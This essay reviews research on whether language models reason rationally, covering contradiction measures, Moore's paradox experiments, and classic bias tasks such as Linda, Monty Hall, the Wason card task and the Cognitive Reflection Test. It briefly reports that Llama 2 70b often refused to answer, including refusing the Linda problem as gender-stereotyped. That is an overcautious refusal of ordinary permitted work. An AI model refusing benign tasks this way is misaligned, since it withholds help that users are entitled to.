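Philosophers still disagree about the preface paradox. In 1965, Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, so the author ought to change the set. Makinson called this result "perhaps unwelcome". In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepted that inconsistent belief can be rational and proposed criteria for when to keep an inconsistent set.

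Clarke denies that the author is inconsistent. He imagines a historian, Jennifer, whom a questioner accuses of arrogance after a series of lectures. The questioner argues that because she believes all of her claims, she must believe that she has made no errors. The accusation sounds absurd, and Jennifer can reasonably reply that she never addressed whether she had made any errors. On Clarke's account, the context changes between the book and the preface, and with it the possibilities that the author means to rule out, so the author's beliefs do not conflict.

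None of this excuses a model that affirms both "Vampires exist" and "Vampires do not exist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on Kyburg's behalf that inconsistency is tolerable across a great many statements but becomes intolerable as the set shrinks, and here the set has only two. The preface author doesn't know which of his claims is wrong, whereas anyone who understands the two vampire sentences can see that they contradict each other.

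The preface does, however, expose a gap in the formula. Suppose a model affirms that Ana is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carl, and that Carl is older than Ana. These claims cannot all be true, but none is the negation of another, so the model may not count as inconsistent. A test that negates statements one at a time may also miss the problem. The gap would close only for a reasoner who drew every consequence of his beliefs, because he would infer that Carl is not older than Ana and so contradict himself directly. The definition is therefore too wide, because an excellent reasoner meets it after one slip, and also too narrow, because a reasoner whose beliefs about three people's ages make no sense may not meet it.

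### What the equilibrium analogy adds

If the formulas fit almost everyone, what distinguishes unstable rationality is most likely the comparison with unstable equilibrium. The mechanics of such an equilibrium make the claim more precise.

An object is in equilibrium when the forces on it cancel. Suppose something moves it a small distance $x$. At the bottom of a bowl, a marble then feels a force of about $-kx$, where $k$ is a positive constant, and this pushes it back. On top of a dome the force is about $+kx$, which pushes it further away. For a marble of mass $m$ on the dome, Newton's second law gives

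$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = kx,$$

and after a moment $x$ grows roughly in proportion to $e^{t\sqrt{k/m}}$. A marble that starts a tenth as far from the top takes somewhat longer to roll off, but it still ends up on the floor. How far it falls depends on the height of the dome and hardly at all on the size of the push.

Applied to a test, the high place is a good score and the push is a change to the questions. The claim is then that a small change causes a loss out of all proportion to it. This separates reasoners whom the formulas lump together. The well-read woman with her handful of false beliefs would keep nearly all of her score if someone reworded the test. A man who firmly believes in vampires, Yetis and spirits would keep his bad score. Neither is unstable, though both are inaccurate. An unstable respondent would do well on the first version and badly on the second, and no formula about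 a fixed set of beliefs can express that. (Smullyan had already used "unstable" for a reasoner who believes that he believes something when he does not, which is a different idea altogether.)

The analogy is limited because a marble that has rolled off the dome stays off. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model begins every new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. Asking it a question in Spanish on Monday doesn't change its English answer on Tuesday. In a model, the disturbance is a difference between two questions, and someone has to decide when that difference is small.

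This matters because Sundaram and Alwar's two disturbances are of different kinds. Translating a statement should leave the answer unchanged, so a changed answer is a sign of instability. Negating it adds a single word but should reverse the answer. A respondent who rates both a statement and its negation 5 has failed because the answer did not move, so the comparison to a toppling pencil fits poorly. The comparison would still be fair if negation ruined the overall score on a properly re-keyed questionnaire, but that is a separate question from whether any one pair of answers conflicts.

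Testing the claim requires comparing a model's score on the original questions with its score on an altered set for which the right answers are known. People also need to take both versions. If the scores of people who started level with the model fell just as much, the instability would be real but not peculiar to models.

### Measuring a contradiction

Contradiction itself can have a measure too, in place of a formula that a reasoner either satisfies or does not. On a scale from 1 to 5, let $x$ be the rating of a statement and $y$ the rating of its negation. A consistent respondent's ratings add up to 6, so

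$$c = |x + y - 6|$$

measures how far the pair is from consistency, from 0 to a maximum of 4. Suppose someone rates "The Loch Ness Monster is just an urban legend" 4, and also gives a 4 to "The Loch Ness Monster is not just an urban legend". Then $c = |4 + 4 - 6| = 2$. He has leaned towards agreement both times, and the measure puts him halfway to the worst possible result.

The table applies the idea to imaginary respondents. It keeps the sign of $x + y - 6$, because a positive number indicates too much agreement and a negative one too much disagreement. The last column gives the average distance of the two ratings from the neutral answer, 3.

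| Respondent | "Vampires exist" | "Vampires do not exist" | $x + y - 6$ | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sceptic | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Firm believer | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always neutral | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | +4 | 2 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Hesitant sceptic | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A developer could train a chatbot to decline every question and get the same perfect result as the always-neutral respondent. Researchers who report $c$ should therefore also report the distance from neutral. Neither number measures whether the answers are true, as the example of the firm believer shows.

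Someone who picked every rating at random, with all five equally likely, would have an average $c$ of 1.6. If the appendix to Sundaram and Alwar's paper does give GPT-4's ratings of the negated statements, GPT-4's average was about 1.1, which is closer to random than to perfect. The spread of $c$ is more informative than this average, because most pairs matched exactly and nearly all the rest were as bad as possible, a pattern very unlike random ratings.

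A small value may not reflect a real contradiction. A person who rates a statement 2 and its negation 5 may only be reluctant to use the bottom of the scale. Two ratings on the same side of 3 are stronger evidence of a contradiction, provided the second sentence really is the negation of the first.

### Contradictory answers and contradictory beliefs

This measure captures only a model's answers. Sundaram and Alwar acknowledge that contradictory answers may not reflect contradictory beliefs.

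Clarke observes that someone who accidentally writes "$p$ and not $p$" when he meant "$p$ and $q$" has made an error without being irrational. It would be troubling if he believed what he wrote. A chatbot that agrees with a statement and its negation may have misread the word "not", or it may have answered as though the two statements came from different speakers. It may also have nothing on the subject that counts as a belief.

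Donald Davidson and David Lewis would take the last possibility seriously, because they held that coherence is a precondition for having beliefs at all. On Davidson's view, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain it, isolated "beliefs" that do not fit with one another would not really be beliefs. If that is right, only a mostly coherent reasoner can satisfy $Bp \land B\neg p$, because a respondent that contradicted itself on every subject would have no beliefs.

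Herrmann and Levinstein apply this idea to language models. They doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering bets, do not work on a program that cannot collect winnings. But researchers can inspect the numbers inside a model while it processes a sentence, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating a pattern in those numbers as belief-like. The pattern should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth. It should be coherent, staying the same when a sentence is rephrased and reversing when the sentence is negated. It should be uniform, so that the same pattern marks truth in geography and in arithmetic. And the model should use the pattern in producing its output. Each standard is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein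 do not expect perfect coherence from models any more than from people.

An earlier failure illustrates the need for several standards. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers as it processes a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true. It did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Most likely the probe had been detecting something other than truth, so it would be rash to conclude that the model believed contradictions about penguins.

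The same doubt applies to a questionnaire. If a model's ratings don't reverse when a statement is negated, the questionnaire may have failed to detect the model's beliefs. Coherent results don't prove that a method has detected beliefs either, because a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could reverse under negation without representing the model's own view.

A small experiment suggests that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its internal states. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 85 statements to classify as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The model labelled half of the 24 plain contradictions as paradoxical, and only 7 of the 17 coherent statements as coherent. Lee then trained probes to separate coherent statements from the rest. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79,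 compared with 0.67 for the model's own answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two groups, so guessing would give 0.5.

The model's internal state seems to contain information about incoherence that its answers only partly reflect. But this result comes from one small model, and Lee chose the best of 35 layers. The coherent statements also all served as controls, so the probe may have picked up another difference between controls and targets. Lee also stresses that a probe cannot show that the model uses the information, and such use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards.

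### Moore's paradox

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" connects belief and assertion more closely than any questionnaire item. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it may well be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but is absurd to say. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts $p$ presents himself as believing $p$, which the speaker then denies.

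The inconsistency formula does not cover Moore's sentence. Someone who accepted the sentence would believe $p$ and also believe that he does not believe $p$, or $Bp \land B\neg Bp$. The first belief is about the weather and the second is about his own mind, so he need not believe any statement along with its negation. He is still inaccurate, because he believes $p$ while thinking that he does not.

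In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested how language models handle such sentences. They ran 12 models, mostly from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families but including Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", to make Moorean sentences ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), harmless ones ending in "but that's okay", and flat contradictions ending in "but it isn't". They told the model that a woman called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether what she said made sense.

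Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning was the only exception. Rewording made little difference. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the second half of the sentence or inserted other material before it, a few individual models became more willing to accept the sentence, but no family of models did.

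Changing the situation did change the verdict. In one version, Robin reads the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet at her teacher's request and then adds her own comment, so she is no longer vouching for what the worksheet claims. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without. Acceptance of harmless sentences rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of a Moorean sentence that was not on the worksheet fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models evidently responded to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

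Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these verdicts by thinking about Robin's state of mind. They put each model in two roles. As speaker, it rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of 12 situations. As listener, it heard a sentence and rated how likely each situation was. If the listener reasons about the speaker, the two sets of ratings should obey

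$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s),$$

where $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in situation $s$ says sentence $u$, $P(s)$ is the prior probability of the situation, and $L(s \mid u)$ is the listener's conclusion. In particular, a listener should rule out any situation in which the speaker would never say the sentence.

Most of the models failed to do this. Suppose that Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most models had her say that the walkway is not safe, and ruled out the Moorean sentence. As listeners, many of the same models accepted this situation as one that could have produced that sentence. With reasoning on, listeners accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that the same model had excluded as speaker, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted 2% to 34%. The written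 reasoning of the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and apply it as a rule. They add that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

Robin is a fictional character, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models themselves believe anything, but it does complicate the picture of unstable rationality. The models' competence survived rewording, the kind of small change that should have broken it, and responded sensibly to a change that mattered. The inconsistency appeared only when the researchers compared two different tasks, and neither of Sundaram and Alwar's disturbances would have found it.

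### Whether contradictory text makes contradictory models

Written out in full, Sundaram and Alwar's conjecture about the training text, $\mathcal{D}$, is

$$(p \in \mathcal{D}) \land (\neg p \in \mathcal{D}) \to \exists p\,(Bp \land B\neg p).$$

As written, the formula is almost impossible to test. Any large collection of human writing contains claims that the Loch Ness Monster exists and claims that it doesn't, so every large model meets the condition. The formula also does not require the contradiction in the answers to concern the same subject as the contradiction in the text, so a model trained on conflicting accounts of the monster would confirm it by contradicting itself about graphology.

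Sundaram and Alwar make a better claim in their prose than in their formula, that text which *frequently* takes inconsistent positions leads to *more* inconsistency. An experimenter could test this by varying how often the text is inconsistent, but they did not. They propose training models on common unwarranted beliefs together with the arguments against them. This may well be good advice, but it would put both $p$ and $\neg p$ into the training text, which is the condition that, under their formula, causes inconsistency.

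Conflicting text may not always produce conflicting beliefs. Many people who read conflicting newspapers conclude that the matter is uncertain or that the newspapers disagree. A model that did the same might rate both a disputed statement and its negation 3, and $c$ would be 0.

Chance makes contradictory answers harder to interpret. Suppose a model trained on text that disagrees about $p$ agrees with $p$ with probability $a$, and handles negation perfectly, so that it agrees with $\neg p$ with probability $1 - a$. If someone asks about each sentence once, in separate conversations, the two answers contradict each other with probability $2a(1-a)$. This is about 2% when $a$ is 99%, 18% when $a$ is 90%, and 50% when $a$ is 50%. A model that merely reflects the disagreement in its training text could therefore contradict itself often, even though it handles negation perfectly.

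A proper test would use invented facts, so that information from other sources could not interfere. Researchers could write thousands of short texts about an imaginary island and train several small models from scratch on different collections of them. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can control a model's evidence through its training data, but cannot control a person's evidence in this way. In one collection, every text would say that the harbour freezes in winter. In others, 10%, 25% or 50% of the texts would say that it doesn't, but the total number of mentions would stay the same. Every collection would also need the same number of negative sentences about other matters, because otherwise differences between the models might only reflect how well they had learned negation. The researchers would then test each model many times on each statement and its negation, using wordings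 that were not in the training data.

If Sundaram and Alwar are right, the models trained on more conflicting texts should agree with both the statement and its negation more often than not, and the contradiction should remain after averaging over many runs. If the contradiction appears in single pairs of answers but disappears from the averages, the models have learned that the evidence is divided. If the models trained on perfectly consistent text contradict themselves just as often, the problem is how they process negation, and cleaning up the training data would not fix it.

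## Twelve reasoning problems, each asked ten times

A questionnaire like the PEUBI is weak evidence about reasoning, because a belief can be probably wrong, as a belief in vampires is, without breaking any rule of logic. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested reasoning more directly, using problems whose answers follow from logic or probability. They published their results in *Royal Society Open Science* in June 2024, a month after Sundaram and Alwar's preprint, and similarly concluded that language models are irrational, but not in the way people are.

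The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard (the forerunner of Gemini), Anthropic's Claude 2, and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All seven are now obsolete. Most of the twelve tasks came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who designed problems that lead people into predictable mistakes.

In the Linda problem, respondents read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, then rank three statements by likelihood: she is a bank clerk, she is active in the feminist movement, and she is both. Many people rank "both" above "bank clerk", which is the same mistake as thinking that rain and a late bus together are more likely than rain. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

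In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car rather than a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, though it can seem to make no difference. The first choice is right only one time in three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door.

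Another task concerns a test for HIV. One person in 10,000 is infected, the test detects every infection, and it gives a false alarm for one uninfected person in 10,000. The chance that somebody who tests positive is infected is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 1}{0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.5.$$

People who give a much higher figure have usually confused the chance that an infected person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is infected.

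### Sorting the answers to the card task

Peter Wason's selection task, which he introduced in 1966, illustrates how the researchers sorted the answers. The respondent sees four cards, E, K, 4 and 7, and is asked which ones he must turn over to check a rule: if there is a vowel on one side of a card, there is an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so he must turn over the E, which might have an odd number on its back, and the 7, which might have a vowel. Nothing on the back of the K or the 4 could break the rule, yet people typically choose the E and the 4.

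Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recorded whether each final answer was correct and, separately, whether it was "human-like". They counted a response as human-like if it gave a correct answer with sound reasoning or a wrong answer that matched the bias the task was designed to reveal. The table applies their scheme to the card task, with invented explanations.

| Cards chosen | Explanation given | Category |
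|---|---|---|
| E and 7 | Only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule | Correct, human-like |
| E and 7 | Every consonant must have an odd number | Correct, not human-like |
| E and 4 | The rule is about vowels and even numbers | Incorrect, human-like |
| K and 4 | K is a vowel | Incorrect, not human-like |
| 7 | Both E and 7 could break the rule | Incorrect, not human-like |

"Human-like" is an awkward label for the top row. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* that fewer than 10% of people choose the right pair of cards in abstract versions of this task. A model that always chose E and 7 for the right reason would therefore count as perfectly human-like, even though few people choose those cards. The label is more informative when applied only to wrong answers.

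### What the models got wrong

GPT-4 gave a correct answer with sound reasoning in 69.2% of its 120 responses, Claude 2 in 55.0%, and the smallest Llama 2 in 2.5%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published proportions, gives the share of each model's wrong answers that matched a human bias.

| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, unsound reasoning | Wrong | No answer | Human-like share of wrong answers |
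|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 19.2% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 34.2% | 0.8% | 37% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 40.8% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 65.8% | 0.8% | 33% |
| Llama 2 70b | 15.0% | 5.0% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13b | 5.0% | 19.2% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7b | 2.5% | 19.2% | 77.5% | 0.8% | 22% |

The largest Llama 2 model often refused to answer. It refused the Linda problem, for example, on the grounds that the problem contained harmful gender stereotypes.

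Most of each model's errors differed from those people make. Across all seven models, 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) matched a human bias. This is the basis for Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's first conclusion, that language models do not fail at these tasks in the way people do.

The conclusion holds on average, but much less well for some tasks. The four models that did best (GPT-4, Claude 2, Bard and GPT-3.5) made 56 human-like errors between them, and the task-by-task results imply that at least 45 of these came from the Linda problem and two versions of the card task. Well over half of the wrong answers on those three tasks were human-like, compared with fewer than 10% on the other nine. Bard made the typical human mistake on the original card task in all ten runs.

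The question format probably explains part of this difference. Someone ranking the three statements about Linda at random would put "both" above "bank clerk" half the time, and so would often seem to share the human bias. The HIV question allows any percentage as an answer, and few wrong answers match the bias. A model that understood the problem but made an arithmetic mistake would be classed as unlike a human, although people make such mistakes too. All seven models did worse on the tasks that involved calculation, so this may have happened quite often.

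Correct answers could also be misleading. One task describes two school programmes, one with 65% boys and the other with 45%, and asks which one a class with 55% boys probably belongs to. GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose the right programme in all ten runs, but their reasoning was never sound.

### Right reasoning and a wrong answer

One version of the card task uses postal letters instead of cards. A letter to the USA needs at least a 90-cent stamp, and the respondent sees one side of each of four letters: a 90-cent stamp, the word Italy, a 50-cent stamp, and the word USA. The logic is the same, so the respondent must check the letter with the 50-cent stamp and the one marked USA.

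In the example Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi print, Bard went through the four letters one at a time and correctly said that both of these needed checking. But in its opening and closing lines it named only the letter marked USA. Bard never gave the right final answer to this version. Across all the tasks, 16 of its 120 responses combined sound reasoning with a wrong answer.

Bard stated its answer before explaining it, which may have caused the mistake. A model that writes one token at a time can't go back and correct its opening line, and that line becomes part of the text it is continuing. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, should be less prone to this mistake. In any case, a wrong answer of this kind is poor evidence that Bard could not follow the logic.

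### Why easier versions mostly did not help

People find the letters easier than the cards. Psychologists have also written easier versions of the HIV and Monty Hall problems, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi expected these to help the models too. Only the HIV problem clearly became easier. Its simpler version uses counts of people instead of percentages. Out of 10,000 people, the one who is infected tests positive, and so does one of the 9,999 others. GPT-3.5 went from one correct answer in ten to six, GPT-4 from five to seven, and Claude 2 from three to ten.

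On the card task, GPT-4 gave nine correct answers out of ten, but only six when letters replaced the cards. Claude 2 fell from six to four, and GPT-3.5 and Bard scored zero on both versions. These four models could not improve on the Monty Hall problem because they always answered the original correctly. The three Llama 2 models did somewhat worse with the extra help.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had seen the famous versions in training. The responses provide some evidence for this. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem in nine of its ten answers to the original and in none of its answers to the easier version. Bard was the only model to name the Linda problem, which it did in every run, and the only one that always solved it. However, Claude 2 always solved the Monty Hall problem without naming it, so the lack of a name in a model's answer doesn't show that the problem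 was new to it. A drop from nine correct answers to six could also easily be due to chance.

### Whether people would vary too

The models often gave different answers to the same problem. In 46 of the 84 combinations of model and task, the model was right in some runs but not in others. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's second conclusion is that this variation is a further form of irrationality and a clear difference between models and people.

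The study shows that these models' answers varied, but not that they varied more than people's would. People normally answer each problem only once, so we don't know how often they would change their answers. This is hard to measure because people, unlike a model in a new conversation, remember the question and their previous answer. An experimenter could wait several weeks before asking again, or use problems with the same structure and a different story.

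The temperature setting adds to the uncertainty. Other researchers had set it to zero so that a model would give the same answer each time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the default because they expected most users to do the same, and because they thought a temperature of zero hides how much a small change in the setting can alter the results. Their argument is good if the aim is to find out what users will see, but weaker if the aim is to study irrationality, since some of the variation comes from the random draw and not from how well the model handles the problem. They also used public chat pages for five of the seven models, and the default may have differed between them.

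A model's answers could vary even on problems it usually solved. GPT-4 was right in more than half of its runs on eleven tasks and in exactly half on the twelfth, so a user who asked each question ten times and took the most common answer would have done very well. Asking again would not have helped with Bard on the card problem, because it gave the same wrong answer every time.

Two University of Houston studies from 2025 tested models of roughly the same age, so they mostly add evidence about that generation of models. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) put each question to six models twelve times over 30 days. In one question, a disease affects 5 people in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 15% of healthy people, so a positive result means about a 3% chance of disease. GPT-3.5 answered 25% and then 54%. Llama answered 85%, which is the typical human error,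 and then 5%, which is nearly right. GPT-4 was consistent but wrong, answering 25% and 26%. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 240 problems of similar kinds but averaged the results of five rounds, which hides any variation between them. Neither study reports how often people give the same answer when asked again.

### Familiar problems and new ones

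In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated classic bias tests on the latest commercial models and did not see the errors that earlier studies had reported. They suspected that the models recognised the problems, so they also wrote disguised versions with the same mathematical structure but a different story.

The study tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran every problem four times. The models were almost perfect on well-known paradoxes, except for one about combining statistics from different groups. On disguised versions, performance fell by more than 20% on average, and the configurations without reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models recognized the original paradoxes in the disguised versions, so the comparison may understate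 how much models benefit from familiarity.

One of the new problems alters the Monty Hall game so that the famous answer, to switch doors, is wrong. One door hides a car, and the other two each hide a sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune for its return, and the contestant wants that sheep. She can recognise it, but the host can't. She picks a door. The host then opens one of the other doors, chosen at random from those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. Should she switch?

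She should stay. If she first picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If she picked the car, he had a 50% chance of revealing it. If she picked the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it at all. The three first choices were equally likely, so the chance that she already has the valuable sheep is

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 0} = \frac23.$$

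Several models told her to switch. This error doesn't fit easily into either of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's categories. The usual human bias is to think that switching makes no difference, but a person who had memorised the answer to the famous problem might well make the same mistake as the models.

Avena and colleagues also compared 50 textbook exercises, on which the models averaged 96%, with 20 counterintuitive problems, on which they averaged 59%. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive set, at 84%. This gap is harder to interpret, because the two sets differ in more than familiarity and no people were tested on either. It does show that good results on ordinary probability exercises do not reliably predict good results on problems designed to mislead.

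Adding a wrong suggestion to a problem lowered accuracy by a further 11% when the suggestion was just a number, and by 34% when it was a mistaken argument that another model had written. Every configuration lost some accuracy, and reasoning did not clearly reduce the loss.

The Linda problem is a more extreme example of the effect of wording. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a fast decision model (not a chatbot) that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the original version and wrongly all 500 times on an edited version, where its average confidence was about 95%.

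The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev committed the conjunction fallacy in 54% of its responses. It was always wrong on nine of the scenarios and always right on eleven. On two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Jev writes out no reasoning, so these results may not carry over to reasoning models. But they are close to what Sundaram and Alwar meant, since small changes made the difference between always right and always wrong. Jev's choice never varied between runs of the same version, so an experimenter who only repeats one question can miss the problem entirely.

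Abe and colleagues wrote 160 new versions of the card task, which gave a less drastic result. Half had arbitrary rules about letters and numbers, and half had rules about what somebody must or must not do, such as a rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. The table shows the results for the four reasoning models, which were given no worked examples.

| Reasoning model | Rules of obligation | Arbitrary rules |
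|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32b | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14b | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |

Even the lowest of these scores is far above the human success rate on the abstract task. Scores varied widely among models without special training in reasoning. On the rules of obligation, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 17.5% and the largest scored 77.5%.

In the newer study, every model did better on rules of obligation than on abstract rules, as people do. In the earlier one, GPT-4 and Claude 2 did slightly worse with letters and stamps than with the original abstract cards. Training data could explain the difference. The original card problem was famous and the stamp version was not, which gave the abstract version an advantage. The newer study removed that advantage by using new problems of both kinds. This explanation is plausible but not certain,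 because the studies also tested different models.

### Whether the errors have become more human-like

Abe and colleagues also used the new card problems to examine why models choose the wrong cards. One theory is that people look for cases that confirm the rule. Another, called matching bias, is that they choose whatever the rule mentions and ignore the word "not". Under the rule "if the number is odd, the letter is not a capital", a person looking for confirmation would turn over a small letter, while a person matching words would turn over a capital, which is correct because a capital could break the rule.

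The models' choices fitted matching bias better. On rules of obligation without negation, gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could show a broken requirement 55% of the time. It did so 95% of the time when the requirement was negative, which made the right card match the words of the rule. Adding "not" therefore improved its answers, which complicates Sundaram and Alwar's claim that negation damages a model's rationality. The pattern was less clear for reasoning models on the arbitrary rules, where some of their wrong choices went against matching.

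Errors on new logic problems also seem to have become more human-like as models have improved. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theory that people treat a premise as a question with several possible answers, and too quickly drop the answers that don't match the next piece of information. In one example, either Mary has an ace and somebody else has a king, or John has a queen and somebody else has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could also have a king if John has a queen and somebody else has a jack.

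The researchers used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and set them in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models could not have memorised them. They tested 38 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that users rated more highly in side-by-side comparisons tended to make a larger share of their errors in the way the theory predicted (correlation 0.36). The higher-rated models did not answer correctly more often, and the average model got only 41% of the problems right.

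This is the strongest evidence against extending Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's first conclusion to later models, but the correlation is moderate. No people attempted these 383 problems, so "human-like" here means an error that the theory predicts. Reversing the order of the premises, which affects people too, turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's into correct answers. Some of those answers might have changed anyway if the researchers had repeated the original questions.

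Results on everyday reasoning partly point the other way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on questions about cause and effect, and found that the questions people got wrong tended to be difficult for models too. People averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Those two models matched the human pattern less closely. These results don't contradict Richardson and colleagues, because a model can make fewer errors than people and still make the same kinds of errors.

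The type of question also matters. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) classified answers from 2023 and 2024 models as rational, human-like or neither. On ten questions about beliefs, including probability problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave all ten. On six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, and Claude 3 Opus gave it four times. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings caused this shift in preferences.

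Recent models can fail to show human biases on familiar tests, even when their instructions call for those biases. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models detailed information about real people and asked them to answer as those people would. The human sample had shown 16 classic bias effects. Gemma 4 reproduced five of them, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced eleven, the most of any model tested. In one task, only 30% of people always chose the option most likely to win, but all the models did.

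The disappearance of human biases does not prove that a model has better judgement. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) points out that a bias can be a useful shortcut in some circumstances, and that models have biases of their own. This argument applies better to medical or moral choices than to the card task, where the answer "E and 4" is wrong. Even on the card task, it helps to know whether an error is human-like, because people can learn to watch for mistakes they would make themselves. They have less reason to expect that a model that solves the famous Monty Hall problem every time will fail a version in which the prize is a sheep.

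## What a model's score on a human test shows

Sundaram and Alwar treated a good score on a human test as evidence that language models have some rationality. We make the same inference about people. Psychologists have given reasoning tests to many people and checked what else the high scorers are good at, so we have grounds to expect someone who does well on such a test to reason well elsewhere. Researchers have to establish those grounds separately for language models. The chatbots in the founding study did not outscore people overall on the PEUBI, but models have far outscored people on other tests, so the inference still matters.

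### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of short problems that look easier than they are. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but the bat would then cost 110 cents and the pair 120. If the ball costs $b$ cents, the bat costs $b + 100$, so

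$$b + (b + 100) = 110,$$

and $b = 5$. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, and they usually take "10 cents" as a sign that the respondent relied on the fast kind.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 new problems of this type to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and compared the answers with those of 455 people. They called a wrong answer "intuitive" if it was the one the problem was designed to provoke, and "atypical" otherwise. The table shows some of their results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

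| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

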